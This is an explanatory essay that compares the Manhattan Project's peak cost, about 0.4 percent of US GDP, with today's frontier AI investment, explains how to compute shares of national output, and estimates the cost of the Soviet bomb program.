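# The cost of the Manhattan Project and of frontier AI as shares of national output

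## The comparison and how a cost becomes a share of national output

The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs, ran from 1942 to 1946. In its most expensive year it cost about 0.4 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of everything the country produces in a year. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have used that figure as a yardstick since at least 2018. AI investment has now passed it. *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026) puts spending on AI data centers and the equipment inside them at about 0.8 percent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026. Some people infer from numbers like these that governments will end up controlling the most advanced AI, as they did the bomb.

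President Franklin Roosevelt tentatively approved the bomb program in January 1942, and the Army Corps of Engineers managed it. The Corps built a design laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. It also built plants to make two fuels, uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and plutonium at Hanford, Washington, because nobody could be sure which would be practical to make. A civilian commission took over in 1946. This outline comes from a 2009 Congressional Research Service study, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, which is the usual source for the 0.4 percent figure.

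A frontier AI training run is the computation that produces one of the most capable models of its time. It takes place on a cluster, a large set of AI chips linked to work as one computer. A cluster typically costs around ten times as much as the run, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), and remains in use after the run ends. Buildings, chips and power equipment are long-lived assets, so spending on them counts as capital expenditure. Most of this spending comes from the hyperscalers, the few companies that own the largest data center fleets, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle.

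### The basic division

The formula is short:

share of GDP = spending in a year ÷ GDP in the same year

Both numbers are in the dollars of that year, so inflation cancels out and there is no need to choose a price index. This is the method's main advantage for comparing 1945 with 2026. A program's peak-year share is its share in its most expensive year. It measures burden, meaning how much of the country's output went to the program that year.

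The hard part is deciding which spending to count. Two figures for Apollo, the program that landed Americans on the Moon, differ by a factor of two, though both are correct. The Congressional Research Service counts Apollo alone and gives a peak-year share of 0.4 percent, the same as the Manhattan Project's. Berg and Ho's *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (2025), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, explicitly counts all of NASA's spending and gives 0.8 percent for the peak of the Apollo years.

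The Congressional Research Service used budget tables from the U.S. Government Printing Office's *Historical Tables*, which give a GDP of $752.9 billion for fiscal year 1966, the twelve months to June 1966. Apollo's $3.0 billion was 0.40 percent of that. The outlay table in the same *Historical Tables* shows that NASA spent $5,933 million that year, or 0.79 percent of GDP. Both calculations use the same GDP, so the difference comes entirely from the dollar amounts for Apollo and NASA.

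In *A new accounting for Apollo*, Casey Dreier of the Planetary Society, a group that promotes space exploration, uses NASA's old budget submissions to reconstruct Apollo's cost year by year. He adds the program's share of construction, overhead and tracking stations to the direct cost of rockets and spacecraft, and gets $3.33 billion for 1966. So about $0.3 billion of the $2.9 billion gap between the two numerators is Apollo's own overhead, and about $2.6 billion, or nearly nine-tenths, is the rest of NASA. The split is approximate because Dreier counted money when NASA signed contracts for it, while the budget table counts money when the Treasury paid it out.

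| What goes on top (fiscal year 1966) | Amount | Share of fiscal-year GDP ($752.9 billion) | Share of calendar-year GDP ($813.4 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, as the Congressional Research Service counts it | $3.0 billion | 0.40% | 0.37% |
| Apollo with facilities and overhead (Dreier) | $3.33 billion | 0.44% | 0.41% |
| NASA's research and development account | $4.5 billion | 0.60% | 0.55% |
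| All NASA outlays | $5.93 billion | 0.79% | 0.73% |

The $4.5 billion in the third row covers only NASA's research and development account and leaves out construction and administration, as Dreier (2019) points out in *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap*. The Congressional Research Service calls it NASA's total funding, following a table on NASA's history website that labels it "NASA Total." The error doesn't affect the 0.4 percent, which is based on the Apollo line, but it also appears in *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018), an early attempt to work out how long AI spending could keep growing. Carey divided the same $4.5 billion by calendar-year GDP and reported that NASA had peaked at about 0.5 percent.

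The last column uses the current calendar-year figure in the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* series. This figure is 8 percent higher than the fiscal-year figure, mostly because the economy was growing fast and the calendar year ends six months later. Using it lowers the share from 0.8 percent to 0.7 percent. A difference of a tenth of a percentage point between two published shares may come only from the choice of output figure.

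The best boundary depends on the comparison. The Manhattan Project's cost includes the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, so the comparable figure for Apollo is probably the second row, which includes the launch sites and test facilities but excludes the rest of NASA. Even that choice is arguable, since Dreier would add the Gemini flights and the robotic lunar probes, which prepared the way for Apollo but were budgeted separately. Adding them raises the cost of the whole lunar effort from $25.8 billion to $28.0 billion.

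A program's peak year can also depend on whether spending is measured in dollars or as a share of GDP. In Dreier's figures, Apollo's spending in dollars peaked in fiscal 1967 at $3.38 billion, or 0.42 percent of GDP. Its share was higher in fiscal 1964, at 0.50 percent, when the program spent slightly less in a much smaller economy.

### Totals, averages and today's dollars

A peak-year share leaves out how long the effort lasted. The cumulative share includes every year's spending by dividing the whole program's cost by one year's GDP. Apollo's $25.8 billion was 3.4 percent of GDP in 1966, 5.0 percent in 1960, when the program began, and 2.0 percent in 1973, when it ended, so a cumulative share means little unless the year is given. It is the right figure for measuring total effort, such as how many weeks of national output a project used. Apollo used a little under two weeks of output at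 the 1966 rate.

The average annual share is the mean of a program's yearly shares of GDP over its life. Apollo's average, calculated from Dreier's costs and the budget tables' GDP, was 0.24 percent over fourteen years, about half the share in its highest year. Slow starts and long tails lower the averages of long programs. The measure is useful mainly for comparing a short program with a long one.

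Most of the confusion arises over figures in "today's dollars", because the term is used for two different sums. An inflation-adjusted cost is what it would cost to buy the same things at today's prices. A GDP-scaled cost applies the program's share of GDP in its own time to today's GDP, to show how much the country would now spend if it made an equal sacrifice. Dreier calculated both for Apollo in 2019 dollars, and found an inflation-adjusted cost of $264 billion and a GDP-scaled cost of $641 billion. The second is larger because the American economy has grown much faster than prices have.

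The Manhattan Project shows the same spread. The Congressional Research Service puts its whole cost at about $22 billion in 2008 dollars. But in its peak year alone the project took 0.4 percent of GDP, which in 2008 would have been $59 billion. A reader who sees only the first figure will think a large company could have paid for the bomb out of one year's profits, while one who sees only the second will think of it as one of the largest things a country can do. Berg and Ho's version, scaled to 2025 GDP, is about $122 billion a year.

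The GDP-scaled figure is the better guide to how heavy a burden frontier AI would be on a country, while the inflation-adjusted figure is more useful for judging whether a particular buyer has the cash. The burden also depends on whose budget pays. In the Congressional Research Service's table, the Manhattan Project and Apollo had equal peak-year shares of GDP, but the Manhattan Project took 1.0 percent of federal spending and Apollo took 2.2 percent.

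It is easy to confuse the kinds of share, and people who write about AI have done so. Carey took 1 percent of GDP as the most a government might spend on a single AI experiment, on the grounds that the Manhattan Project had peaked at about that level. But the source he quotes puts the project's *three-year* cost at nearly 1 percent of 1945 GDP, which is a cumulative share. Using 0.4 percent instead lowers his ceiling from $200 billion to $80 billion. This hardly changes his conclusion. Carey had the cost of the largest experiments growing tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, so the lower ceiling ends the trend only about half a year sooner.

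Dividing a project's whole cost by a single year's GDP is more misleading when projects are ranked against each other. The investor Tunguz ranks AI against earlier American projects by what he describes as peak single-year spending, with AI infrastructure at 1.6 percent of GDP and the Manhattan Project at 0.9 percent. But 0.9 percent is the result of dividing the Manhattan Project's whole cost, about $2 billion, by 1945 GDP. On his figures, AI's share of GDP is not quite twice the Manhattan Project's, but it would be four times the project's true peak-year share.

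### What else goes wrong in the comparison with AI

Apollo's accounts distinguish the money NASA requested, the money Congress appropriated, the money NASA committed by signing contracts, and the money the Treasury paid out. These amounts differ, and some of the money requested was never appropriated. Dreier found that the history-office table included large sums for re-entry and biomedical tests in 1962 that someone had copied from a budget request. As far as he could tell, NASA never spent them. AI spending isn't recorded in such clear stages, but a company's announcement of a giant data center is closest to a budget request, and the purchases of property and equipment in its quarterly filings are closest to money paid out. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh 2026) gives figures of both kinds. Only its figure for the capital expenditure of five hyperscalers in 2025, which passed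 $400 billion, is money already spent and therefore suitable for comparison with a historical cost. The $800 billion and more for 2026 is a projection, and the $10.3 trillion for 2025 to 2032 is an estimate of what it would cost to build a pipeline of projects, many of which don't exist yet.

That $400 billion also covers five competing companies and many sites, while the Manhattan Project was a single program under a single command. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that one AI campus drawing a gigawatt of power, roughly as much electricity as 850,000 American homes use, costs about $41 billion. If a company paid for all of it in one year, that would be 0.14 percent of 2024 GDP, around a third of the Manhattan Project's peak-year share. A training run on a cluster there would cost a fraction of the $41 billion. So the AI industry as a whole costs more than the Manhattan Project did, but no single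 training run has so far. The industry's total is the wrong numerator for an argument about who can train a frontier model, although it does show how much money private investors have been willing to put up.

The industry's total also includes spending on things other than AI. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) warn in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, that this makes the level of hyperscaler capital expenditure hard to interpret. The total leaves out some AI spending too, because the companies increasingly lease data centers that others have paid to build. The two errors offset each other to some extent, but the companies' filings don't show how much.

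Geography is another source of error, because the hyperscalers build all over the world and report worldwide totals. Dividing such a total by American GDP counts foreign construction but not foreign output. In its estimate of networking equipment, Epoch AI counts 70 percent of the world market as American, a proportion it considers consistent with where the hyperscalers spend. If that is about right, using the worldwide total overstates American spending as a share of GDP by more than two-fifths. Epoch AI's own method avoids most of the problem by starting from official statistics on American construction and equipment. It then counts as AI only the computer spending above the trend of 2015 to 2022, which requires an assumption about what companies would have spent on computers anyway.

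A share of GDP compares spending with the size of the economy, but readers often mistake it for the spending's contribution to GDP. The two differ when the equipment is imported. If an American company buys a billion dollars' worth of servers from Taiwan, the national accounts add a billion to investment and subtract a billion for imports, leaving GDP unchanged. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) gives this as the reason such a large buildout adds so little to measured growth. The import share matters little here because the comparison with the Manhattan Project is about burden, and the company buying the servers has still given up a billion dollars that could have gone elsewhere.

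### State-scale is a size

If a future AI project took 0.4 percent of GDP in a year, it would cost about $117 billion at 2024 GDP. From here on, a *state-scale actor* is any organization, public or private, that can spend about that much a year on one project. It need not be a *state*, which is an organization that taxes, makes law and commands an army. People who infer government control from rising costs often assume, without argument, that a state-scale actor must be a state.

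Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, asked how anyone could tell when artificial general intelligence, AI at least as capable as people across the board, had come within reach of a massively funded engineering effort. They took the share of national output spent on both the Manhattan Project and Apollo, 0.4 percent, and applied it to the economy of the time, which gave about $80 billion a year. They wrote that spending 10 to 100 times as much as existing projects would be "effectively beyond the means of the private sector" and plausible only for several of the wealthiest states. This was reasonable in 2020, when, as they noted, five technology companies had research budgets above $10 billion a year and no AI laboratory had secured funding of even a few billion. But they treated what companies could afford in 2020 as a limit on companies in general. On Van Nieuwerburgh's projection,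 the five hyperscalers will average more than $160 billion each in capital expenditure in 2026. That money goes to many sites and many customers, so it doesn't prove that any of them could put $117 billion into one project, but it makes it very hard to keep treating that sum as beyond the private sector's means.

Carey separated the two ideas more clearly, giving governments a ceiling of $200 billion and companies one of $20 billion, and projecting that companies would run out of money a year or so earlier. His weak point was the company ceiling, which he based on the research budgets of Amazon and Google at the time. Cottier and colleagues were more careful still in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024). They found that the computing cost of frontier training runs had grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016, and concluded that advances at the frontier might be limited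 to "the largest companies and government institutions". That conclusion concerns the size of the organizations and leaves open whether companies or governments will pay.

The Congressional Research Service notes that the government was the customer for both the atomic bomb and the Moon landing. Neither had a private buyer, so even a rich company had no reason to pay for it. Frontier AI, by contrast, has millions of paying customers. The two government programs show that states have spent 0.4 percent of GDP on a single goal when they felt threatened, but they don't show whether a company would do the same for profit.

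People usually mean more than spending when they talk about a Manhattan Project for AI. Berg and Ho give it three core features: the US government starts it, it pools the computing resources of private companies, and its investment reaches a share of GDP like that of the Manhattan Project or Apollo at their peak. The present buildout, at least across the industry as a whole, has met the third, which is the only one about cost, without the other two. An argument that rising costs will lead to government control needs a further premise, such as that costs will exceed what companies can earn or borrow, or that governments will step in for security reasons whatever the cost.

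The term "state-scale" can also mislead in the other direction, because most states have much smaller economies than America's. For a country with an economy a tenth the size, $117 billion a year would be 4 percent of GDP, ten times the Manhattan Project's peak share of US output. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), which considers whether individual countries could build frontier AI, calls the cost of competing at the frontier large, growing and compounding, and puts a single training run above a billion dollars by 2027 if the trend holds. Many governments could pay that once, but far fewer could keep paying as the price doubled or tripled each year, and also pay for the computing cluster.

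## What the Manhattan Project cost and where the 0.4 percent figure comes from

The Manhattan Project had cost $1.75 billion by the end of August 1945, the month of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945, and about $2.2 billion by the end of 1946, all in the dollars of the time. Histories sometimes give the 1946 total as the wartime cost. Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (1999), a Department of Energy history, puts spending at about $2.2 billion "by the end of the war", which is some $440 million too high.

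Almost every published cost figure goes back to *The New World* (1962), the official history by Hewlett and Anderson. Hewlett was chief historian of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that took over the bomb plants, and had access to its classified files. By his own account, the commission's officials could change what he wrote, so the numbers are worth checking against an outside source. This can be done for the book's table of monthly spending, which the historian Stan Norris copied out in a comment under Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013). General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, summarized it in April 1945 in the *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, and put all spending to 31 March 1945 at $1,493 million. The table's monthly figures up to that date add up to the same amount.

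According to the Congressional Research Service, the original estimate was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. The project spent $1.30 billion in those years, nearly nine times the estimate. The final bill, which covers two more years, was fifteen times the estimate. Groves told the Secretary that the work was too new for "even reasonable estimates in advance". His next forecast, $457 million for April to June 1945, was too high. The monthly table shows spending of $171 million for that period.

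### Why the fuel took the money

The best-known breakdown by site comes from *Atomic Audit* (1998), a Brookings study edited by Stephen Schwartz on what American nuclear weapons have cost. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) presents it alongside a split between "plant" and "operations" from the appendix to Hewlett and Anderson's book. The appendix doesn't define the two terms, but Wellerstein guesses that plant means construction and other one-off purchases, while operations means running costs such as wages and electricity.

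| Site or activity | Cost through 1945 (millions) | Share of total | Part of the cost that was plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, all facilities | $1,188 | 63% | 74% |
| – K-25, gaseous diffusion | $512 | 27% | 89% |
| – Y-12, electromagnetic separation | $478 | 25% | 63% |
| – Headquarters and central utilities | $156 | 8% | 65% |
| – Clinton Laboratories | $27 | 1% | 44% |
| – S-50, thermal diffusion | $16 | 1% | 68% |
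| Hanford | $390 | 21% | 87% |
| Special materials, mostly uranium | $103 | 5% | 20% |
| Los Alamos | $74 | 4% | 50% |
| Research and development | $70 | 4% | 91% |
| Government overhead | $37 | 2% | 61% |
| Heavy water plants | $27 | 1% | 59% |
| Total | $1,890 | 100% | 73% |

More than 80 percent of the Manhattan Project's cost went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, which made the fissile material, and 4 percent went to Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bomb.

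Uranium for the Oak Ridge bomb was expensive because the bomb needed uranium-235, which is hard to separate from the rest of the metal. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which behaves identically in chemical reactions, so no chemical process can separate the two. They differ only in weight, by about 1.3 percent. Gosling notes that in 1940 the best laboratory instrument for sorting them by weight would have needed 27,000 years to collect one gram of uranium-235.

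The Army did the sorting on an enormous scale. At K-25, pumps pushed a uranium gas through porous membranes that let slightly more of the lighter atoms through. Each pass enriched the gas only slightly, so it had to go through a long series of membranes. Y-12 vaporized a uranium salt, gave the atoms an electric charge and shot them through a magnetic field, where the lighter ones curved more sharply into a separate collector. S-50 held a uranium liquid between a hot surface and a cold one and drew off the slightly enriched part that gathered at the top.

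Plutonium avoids the sorting problem, since it is a different element from uranium and chemists can extract it. But Hanford first had to make it, in reactors that were huge stacks of graphite with tubes running through them. Operators loaded the tubes with uranium cylinders. After about three months, some of the uranium-238 had turned into plutonium, and the cylinders went to a separate plant for chemical processing.

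Uncertainty about which methods would work raised the cost further. When the project's leaders decided in December 1942 to build the electromagnetic, diffusion and plutonium plants at once, they thought at least one method would fail. None did, but Groves reported that none had proved good enough to let him drop the others. The heavy water plants were also insurance, in case graphite proved unsuitable for the reactors. Some of the duplication proved useful, because the Oak Ridge plants ended up working in sequence, with S-50 and K-25 partly enriching the uranium and Y-12 finishing it. Still, a country that had known in 1942 which methods would work could probably have built its first bomb for less.

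If Wellerstein has read the plant column correctly, nearly three-quarters of the money was what a company would now call capital expenditure, which matters for the comparison with AI. K-25's figure is so high partly because the plant had hardly begun to run, and crews were still completing sections of it in April 1945. Y-12 had the largest running costs of any site, $177 million.

It also makes the cost of a single bomb hard to state. Schwartz divides the spending through August 1945 by the four devices the project had produced and gets an average of $5 billion each, in 1996 dollars. That figure includes the full cost of Oak Ridge and Hanford. Groves expected by late August to have a plutonium bomb ready every ten days, and each of those would have cost far less. Wellerstein thinks the industrial side also explains why Germany never came close to a bomb. Its physicists weren't very far behind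 in the science, but Germany never built production plants.

### Testing the 0.4 percent

The Congressional Research Service's table puts the project's peak at 0.4 percent of GDP and 1.0 percent of federal outlays, and a note under the table gives the peak year as 1946. That year seems odd, since the war had ended and thousands of people were leaving the project. Schwartz names 1944 as the year of highest spending.

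If the same sum was 0.4 percent of GDP and 1.0 percent of outlays, outlays must have been about 40 percent of GDP. Both figures are rounded, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 33 to 47 percent. According to *The Budget for Fiscal Year 2010, Historical Tables*, outlays were 43.6 percent of GDP in fiscal 1944, 41.9 percent in fiscal 1945 and 24.8 percent in fiscal 1946. The two percentages could therefore describe fiscal 1944 or 1945, but not 1946.

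The next table shows the share recomputed from Hewlett and Anderson's monthly table. It gives calendar-year spending as a share of GDP from the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, and fiscal-year spending as a share of both GDP and outlays from the budget tables.

| Period | Spending (millions) | Share of GDP | Share of federal outlays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar 1943 | $345 | 0.17% | – |
| Calendar 1944 | $939 | 0.42% | – |
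| Calendar 1945 | $610 | 0.27% | – |
| Calendar 1946 | $281 | 0.12% | – |
| Fiscal 1944 | $730 | 0.35% | 0.80% |
| Fiscal 1945 | $857 | 0.39% | 0.92% |
| Fiscal 1946 | $356 | 0.16% | 0.64% |

The 0.4 percent figure is therefore correct, but for a different year. Spending peaked in calendar 1944, or in fiscal 1945 by budget year, and both shares round to 0.4 percent. The twelve most expensive consecutive months, April 1944 to March 1945, give the same rounded share because they cost $946 million, compared with $939 million for calendar 1944.

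The 1.0 percent of outlays is slightly high. The peak was 0.92 percent when both project spending and total outlays are measured by fiscal year. The Congressional Research Service probably divided Hewlett and Anderson's calendar-year totals by fiscal-year figures. The $939 million for calendar 1944 is 1.0 percent of outlays and 0.4 percent of GDP using either fiscal 1944 or fiscal 1945 figures. The $2.2 billion total also suggests that the Congressional Research Service used calendar-year data. It describes the total as covering fiscal years 1942 to 1946, but the monthly table reaches only $2.02 billion by June 1946, when fiscal 1946 ended, and $2.19 billion in December.

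The year 1946 in the note is most likely a mistake. Another possible source is Groves's forecast of April 1945, which assumed that the war would go on and put spending in fiscal 1946 at $892 million. That was 0.40 percent of that year's GDP, but it would have been 1.6 percent of outlays, so the forecast can't be the source of both percentages.

Monthly spending peaked at $111 million in August 1944. A full year at that rate would have taken 0.60 percent of GDP. August was the only month above $100 million, and the average for 1944 was $78 million a month. *The Manhattan Project* puts spending at $100 million a month by mid-1944, which readers sometimes mistake for the normal pace.

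Schwartz notes that the annual cost of each facility is apparently unknown, so the 0.42 percent cannot be divided among sites such as K-25 and Hanford.

### The whole cost, then and now

The project's cumulative cost of $2.19 billion was 0.96 percent of 1945 GDP, or about three and a half days of American output. The choice of year hardly matters here, unlike for Apollo, because GDP in current dollars barely changed between 1944 and 1946.

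The project's 0.96 percent share of GDP would be $282 billion in the 2024 economy and closer to $300 billion in the somewhat larger economy of 2025. The peak year alone, at an unrounded 0.42 percent, would be $123 billion in the 2024 economy.

Dividing GDP in current dollars by the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real Gross Domestic Product* series gives the broadest price index, covering everything the economy produces. Adjusting each year's spending for inflation with this index puts the project's cost at about $24 billion in 2017 dollars. Prices have risen by roughly a quarter since 2017, so the project would cost about $30 billion in 2024 dollars.

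The GDP-scaled cost is a little over nine times the inflation-adjusted cost because scaling by GDP accounts for growth in both prices and real GDP (the quantity of goods and services produced), while adjusting for inflation accounts only for prices. US real GDP was a little over nine times as large in 2024 as in 1945. The population was nearly two and a half times as large, and output per person was almost four times as large.

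Published inflation-adjusted figures vary considerably. Schwartz converts $1.89 billion to $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars. The Congressional Research Service converts a larger sum, $2.2 billion, to only $22 billion in 2008 dollars, despite another twelve years of inflation. Wellerstein converts the same $1.89 billion as Schwartz to $30 billion in 2012 dollars, using an index of production workers' wages, which he thought suitable for a project that was mostly construction. The three multiply the original cost by about 11, 10 and 16. No single index is correct for a gaseous diffusion plant, so any figure for the Manhattan Project "in today's dollars" should include the index used.

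### Beside the war, the workforce and the power supply

Norris cites a Pentagon fact sheet that puts the American cost of the Second World War at $288 billion. The bomb accounted for about 0.7 percent of that. By Schwartz's figures, in 1996 dollars, the country spent $20 billion on the bomb through August 1945, compared with $64 billion on tanks and $31.5 billion on conventional bombs, mines and grenades. The B-29 bomber program was similar in size to the Manhattan Project. Wellerstein estimates that the 3,970 aircraft cost about $2.5 billion in the dollars of the time, excluding development.

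Employment peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, two months before spending peaked. That workforce was about 0.2 percent of the labor force, half the project's share of GDP. The labor share is smaller because the headcount covers only the project's own contractors, while spending also included equipment and materials made by workers outside that count.

Far more people worked on the Manhattan Project in total than at any one time. At Hanford, a fifth of the construction workforce left in an average month. Wellerstein found a postwar personnel report showing about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946, equal to roughly 1.1 percent of the labor force, though some workers may be counted twice. He estimates that around half a million people worked on the bomb before the war ended.

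In *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, the physicist Cameron Reed found from the records that Oak Ridge's electricity consumption peaked in August 1945 at about 200 million kilowatt-hours for the month, or 0.9 percent of the roughly 22,700 million generated nationwide. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, the project's district engineer, had mistakenly written in his 1987 autobiography that Oak Ridge used one-seventh of all the power generated in the United States. Editions of the Department of Energy's history repeated the claim, and it still appears on a National Park Service sign at Oak Ridge. Reed suspects that Nichols had in mind the Tennessee Valley Authority, the regional power company that supplied the site, since Oak Ridge's full capacity was about an eighth of the Authority's.

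Even 0.9 percent is high for a project that cost 0.4 percent of GDP at its peak. The comparison also leaves out Hanford and the other sites, so it doesn't fully represent the project.

### What the total leaves out, and how the Army got the money

The $2.2 billion is the spending of the Army's Manhattan District, which leaves out some of the cost of dropping an atomic bomb. The largest known omission is Project Silverplate, in which the Army Air Forces modified 46 B-29s to carry the bombs, trained the crews and supplied their base in the Pacific. Schwartz estimates that Silverplate cost $76 million in 1996 dollars, less than half a percent of the Manhattan Project's cost in the same dollars. That estimate probably excludes the price of the aircraft. Wellerstein puts the price at about $640,000 each, so 46 of them would have added about $29 million in 1940s dollars, still too little to change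 the 0.4 percent figure.

Other help is harder to price. Groves told the Secretary that he had used the Navy's facilities freely and that naval officers held key positions. He also thanked the agencies that controlled wartime labor, industrial production and censorship. Much of the cost of this help was presumably charged to other budgets. Britain sent scientists to all the project's sites and contributed half of the $25 million fund that the two countries used to buy uranium.

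The spending figures also leave out the value of the project's priority access to scarce materials. During the war, a buyer with cash could still wait months for steel or copper, because the government rationed such materials by giving each program a priority rating. The Manhattan District's *General Priorities Program* (1947), part of the Army's internal history, states that the pace of the work depended heavily on these ratings. Other programs had to wait longer as a result, and the accounts don't include those delays. The true burden on the economy was therefore probably somewhat above 0.4 percent of GDP, though nobody has measured by how much.

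The war also made the money easier to find. By fiscal 1944 the government was spending more than two-fifths of GDP, ten times as many dollars as in 1939, and the project accounted for under 1 percent of the budget. After adjusting for prices, the project's 1944 spending would have been about 0.8 percent of 1939 GDP and about 8 percent of that year's federal outlays. A secret program of that relative size would have been very hard to hide in a peacetime budget.

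Officials hid the spending, at first by using money that Congress had voted for other purposes, as the New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson explains in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. By the end of January 1944, the project had spent about $430 million from this money and other funds under the Army's control, according to the monthly table. The next stage needed more than the Army could divert. In February the Secretary of War and his advisers went to the leaders of the House and Senate, who agreed to put $800 million into the military spending bill under the heading "expediting production" and to discourage questions about it. The Congressional Research Service calls the result "essentially a 'blank check.'"

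Groves's memorandum names seven members of Congress who knew the general purpose of the project. Edmondson read the floor debates on the bill and found no one who asked about the item. The few members who grew suspicious made no progress for a long time. The Army repeatedly refused to let Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican who paid for his own inspections of military sites, see Oak Ridge. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste, asked the Secretary of War about the project and agreed to take his word for it. Two years later, after becoming president, Truman learned what the money was for.

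Secrecy partly explains why the original estimate had so little effect. Spending passed $148 million in September 1943, when no plant at Oak Ridge or Hanford had yet produced material for a bomb, and Congress had no chance to object. In the summer of 1944, the project's most expensive of the war, it was still far from clear that any of it would work. K-25 lacked a usable membrane, Y-12 kept breaking down, and Hanford was short of uranium cylinders for its reactors.

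## What the Soviet bomb and later bomb programs cost

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test. The cost of the Soviet program is much harder to determine than that of the Manhattan Project. Historians have published investment plans, headcounts and lists of prizes, but these aren't enough to reliably calculate the program's share of national output for the years up to the test. They do suggest that by the early 1950s the program was a heavier burden on the Soviet economy than the Manhattan Project had been on the American one.

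### Roubles and people

Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put the Soviet bomb program under a Special Committee led by Lavrenty Beria, the head of his secret police. The historian Artemov (2019), in *Мобилизация и конкуренция в советском атомном проекте*, describes a program with no spending limit. The finance ministry learned only how much to reserve under a budget line called "special expenditures". The State Bank gave the factories a special credit line, which the budget later repaid, and builders could start work without an approved design or a cost estimate. Artemov (2020), in *Слагаемые успеха советского Атомного проекта*, points out that the Soviet program, unlike the Manhattan Project, had no overall cost estimate, because no single document set out its stages, deadlines and resources.

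Money still mattered in practice. Artemov quotes Avraamy Zavenyagin, one of the program's managers, who told a Communist Party meeting in July 1953 that Beria used to answer requests for new plants with "To hell with you, you're spending a lot of money." This is weak evidence, because Beria was under arrest by then and everyone at the meeting was expected to denounce him. However, someone making up an accusation would be unlikely to choose reluctance to spend money.

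Artemov reports investment totals starting just after the test. In October 1949 the government approved a plan to make 153 bombs by the end of 1954, with 20 billion roubles of capital investment. A year later it raised the sum to 27 billion, and actual spending was higher. Planners didn't calculate the running costs. In the early 1950s the program received up to 4 percent of all capital investment by Soviet ministries and agencies.

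The rouble figures for the years before the test are fragmentary. Artemov mentions "billions of roubles" invested in a uranium enrichment plant in the Urals that was still not producing what was required in September 1949. Kozlov (2024), in *Премирование за научные работы по специальным заданиям правительства*, found that the government set aside 16.5 million roubles for prizes two months after the test. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director, and Yuly Khariton, the chief bomb designer, received a million roubles each. Judging by the salaries Artemov gives, that was more than a century's pay at the average wage. The whole prize fund, however, was less than a thousandth of the investment planned for the next five years.

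Headcounts are easier to find, but they depend heavily on who is counted as part of the program. The figures below come from Artemov; Shamberg's *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (2001), a study for the US Air Force Academy; and Chernyshev (2025), who works at the Russian weapons laboratory in Sarov.

| Group | People | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet uranium mines (Shamberg) | 565 | April 1945 |
| Bomb design bureau at Sarov, all staff (Chernyshev) | 1,285 | 1947 |
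| Builders of the plutonium plant (Chernyshev) | 45,000 | late 1940s |
| "Atomic Project" workers (Chernyshev) | 63,208 | 1951 |
| Plants and institutes of the two directorates that ran the program (Artemov) | 145,000 | early 1950s |
| Interior ministry's building trust (Artemov) | 260,000 | early 1950s |
| Uranium mines and mills in Eastern Europe (Artemov) | 190,000 | early 1950s |

Chernyshev's total for 1951 is less than half of Artemov's figure for the directorates. Chernyshev doesn't explain what his total covers, but it probably leaves out some of the mining or production staff. The Manhattan Project's peak of 125,310 included construction workers, so the closest Soviet counterpart is the directorates' staff plus the building trust, about 405,000 people, or a little over three times the American peak. Adding the East European miners raises the ratio to nearly five.

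However, this comparison covers different stages of work. The American peak came in 1944, before there was a bomb, while most of the Soviet figures date from when the Soviet Union was building an arsenal. According to Chernyshev, at the end of 1949 the Soviet Union had 19 kilograms of plutonium and the United States had made about 950.

### A rough estimate of the share

Artemov's 4 percent allows a rough estimate for the early 1950s. The program's construction spending as a share of national output is its share of investment multiplied by investment's share of output:

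construction share of output = 4% × (investment ÷ output)

The share of Soviet output that went to ministries' investment is an assumption here. If it was 15 percent, construction for the bomb program took 0.6 percent of output. If it was 30 percent, construction took 1.2 percent. Plant made up nearly three-quarters of the Manhattan Project's cost, so its construction took roughly 0.3 percent of American GDP in 1944, if the split was typical that year. By this estimate, the Soviet burden was two to four times the American one, excluding running costs. The bomb program received at most 4 percent of ministries' investment, so the estimate applies only to its peak years and not to 1945–49.

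Even this range is uncertain, because many costs fell on other ministries. In September 1948 the Special Committee took over the site of a half-built car factory in Novosibirsk for a plant to make uranium metal. The ministry for the car industry had already spent 60 million roubles there. Artemov thinks the suppliers employed hundreds of thousands of people, but says the available data aren't enough to estimate their numbers or the investment in them.

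This difficulty was common across Soviet defense. In *Providing for Defense*, a survey of archival evidence on military supply, Harrison (2001) found that officials kept fairly accurate accounts of defense spending and "every ruble was accounted for somewhere". But civilian and military factories did so much of each other's work that even Soviet leaders would have struggled to work out the total cost of defense.

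Prices were another problem, because officials set them. Harrison describes managers hiding their costs and bargaining for higher prices, while the army pushed for lower ones. Converting roubles to dollars at the official rate would add to the distortion. American weapons delivered during the war looked so cheap at that rate that the Soviet authorities added a tariff in their own accounts to bring them up to domestic prices.

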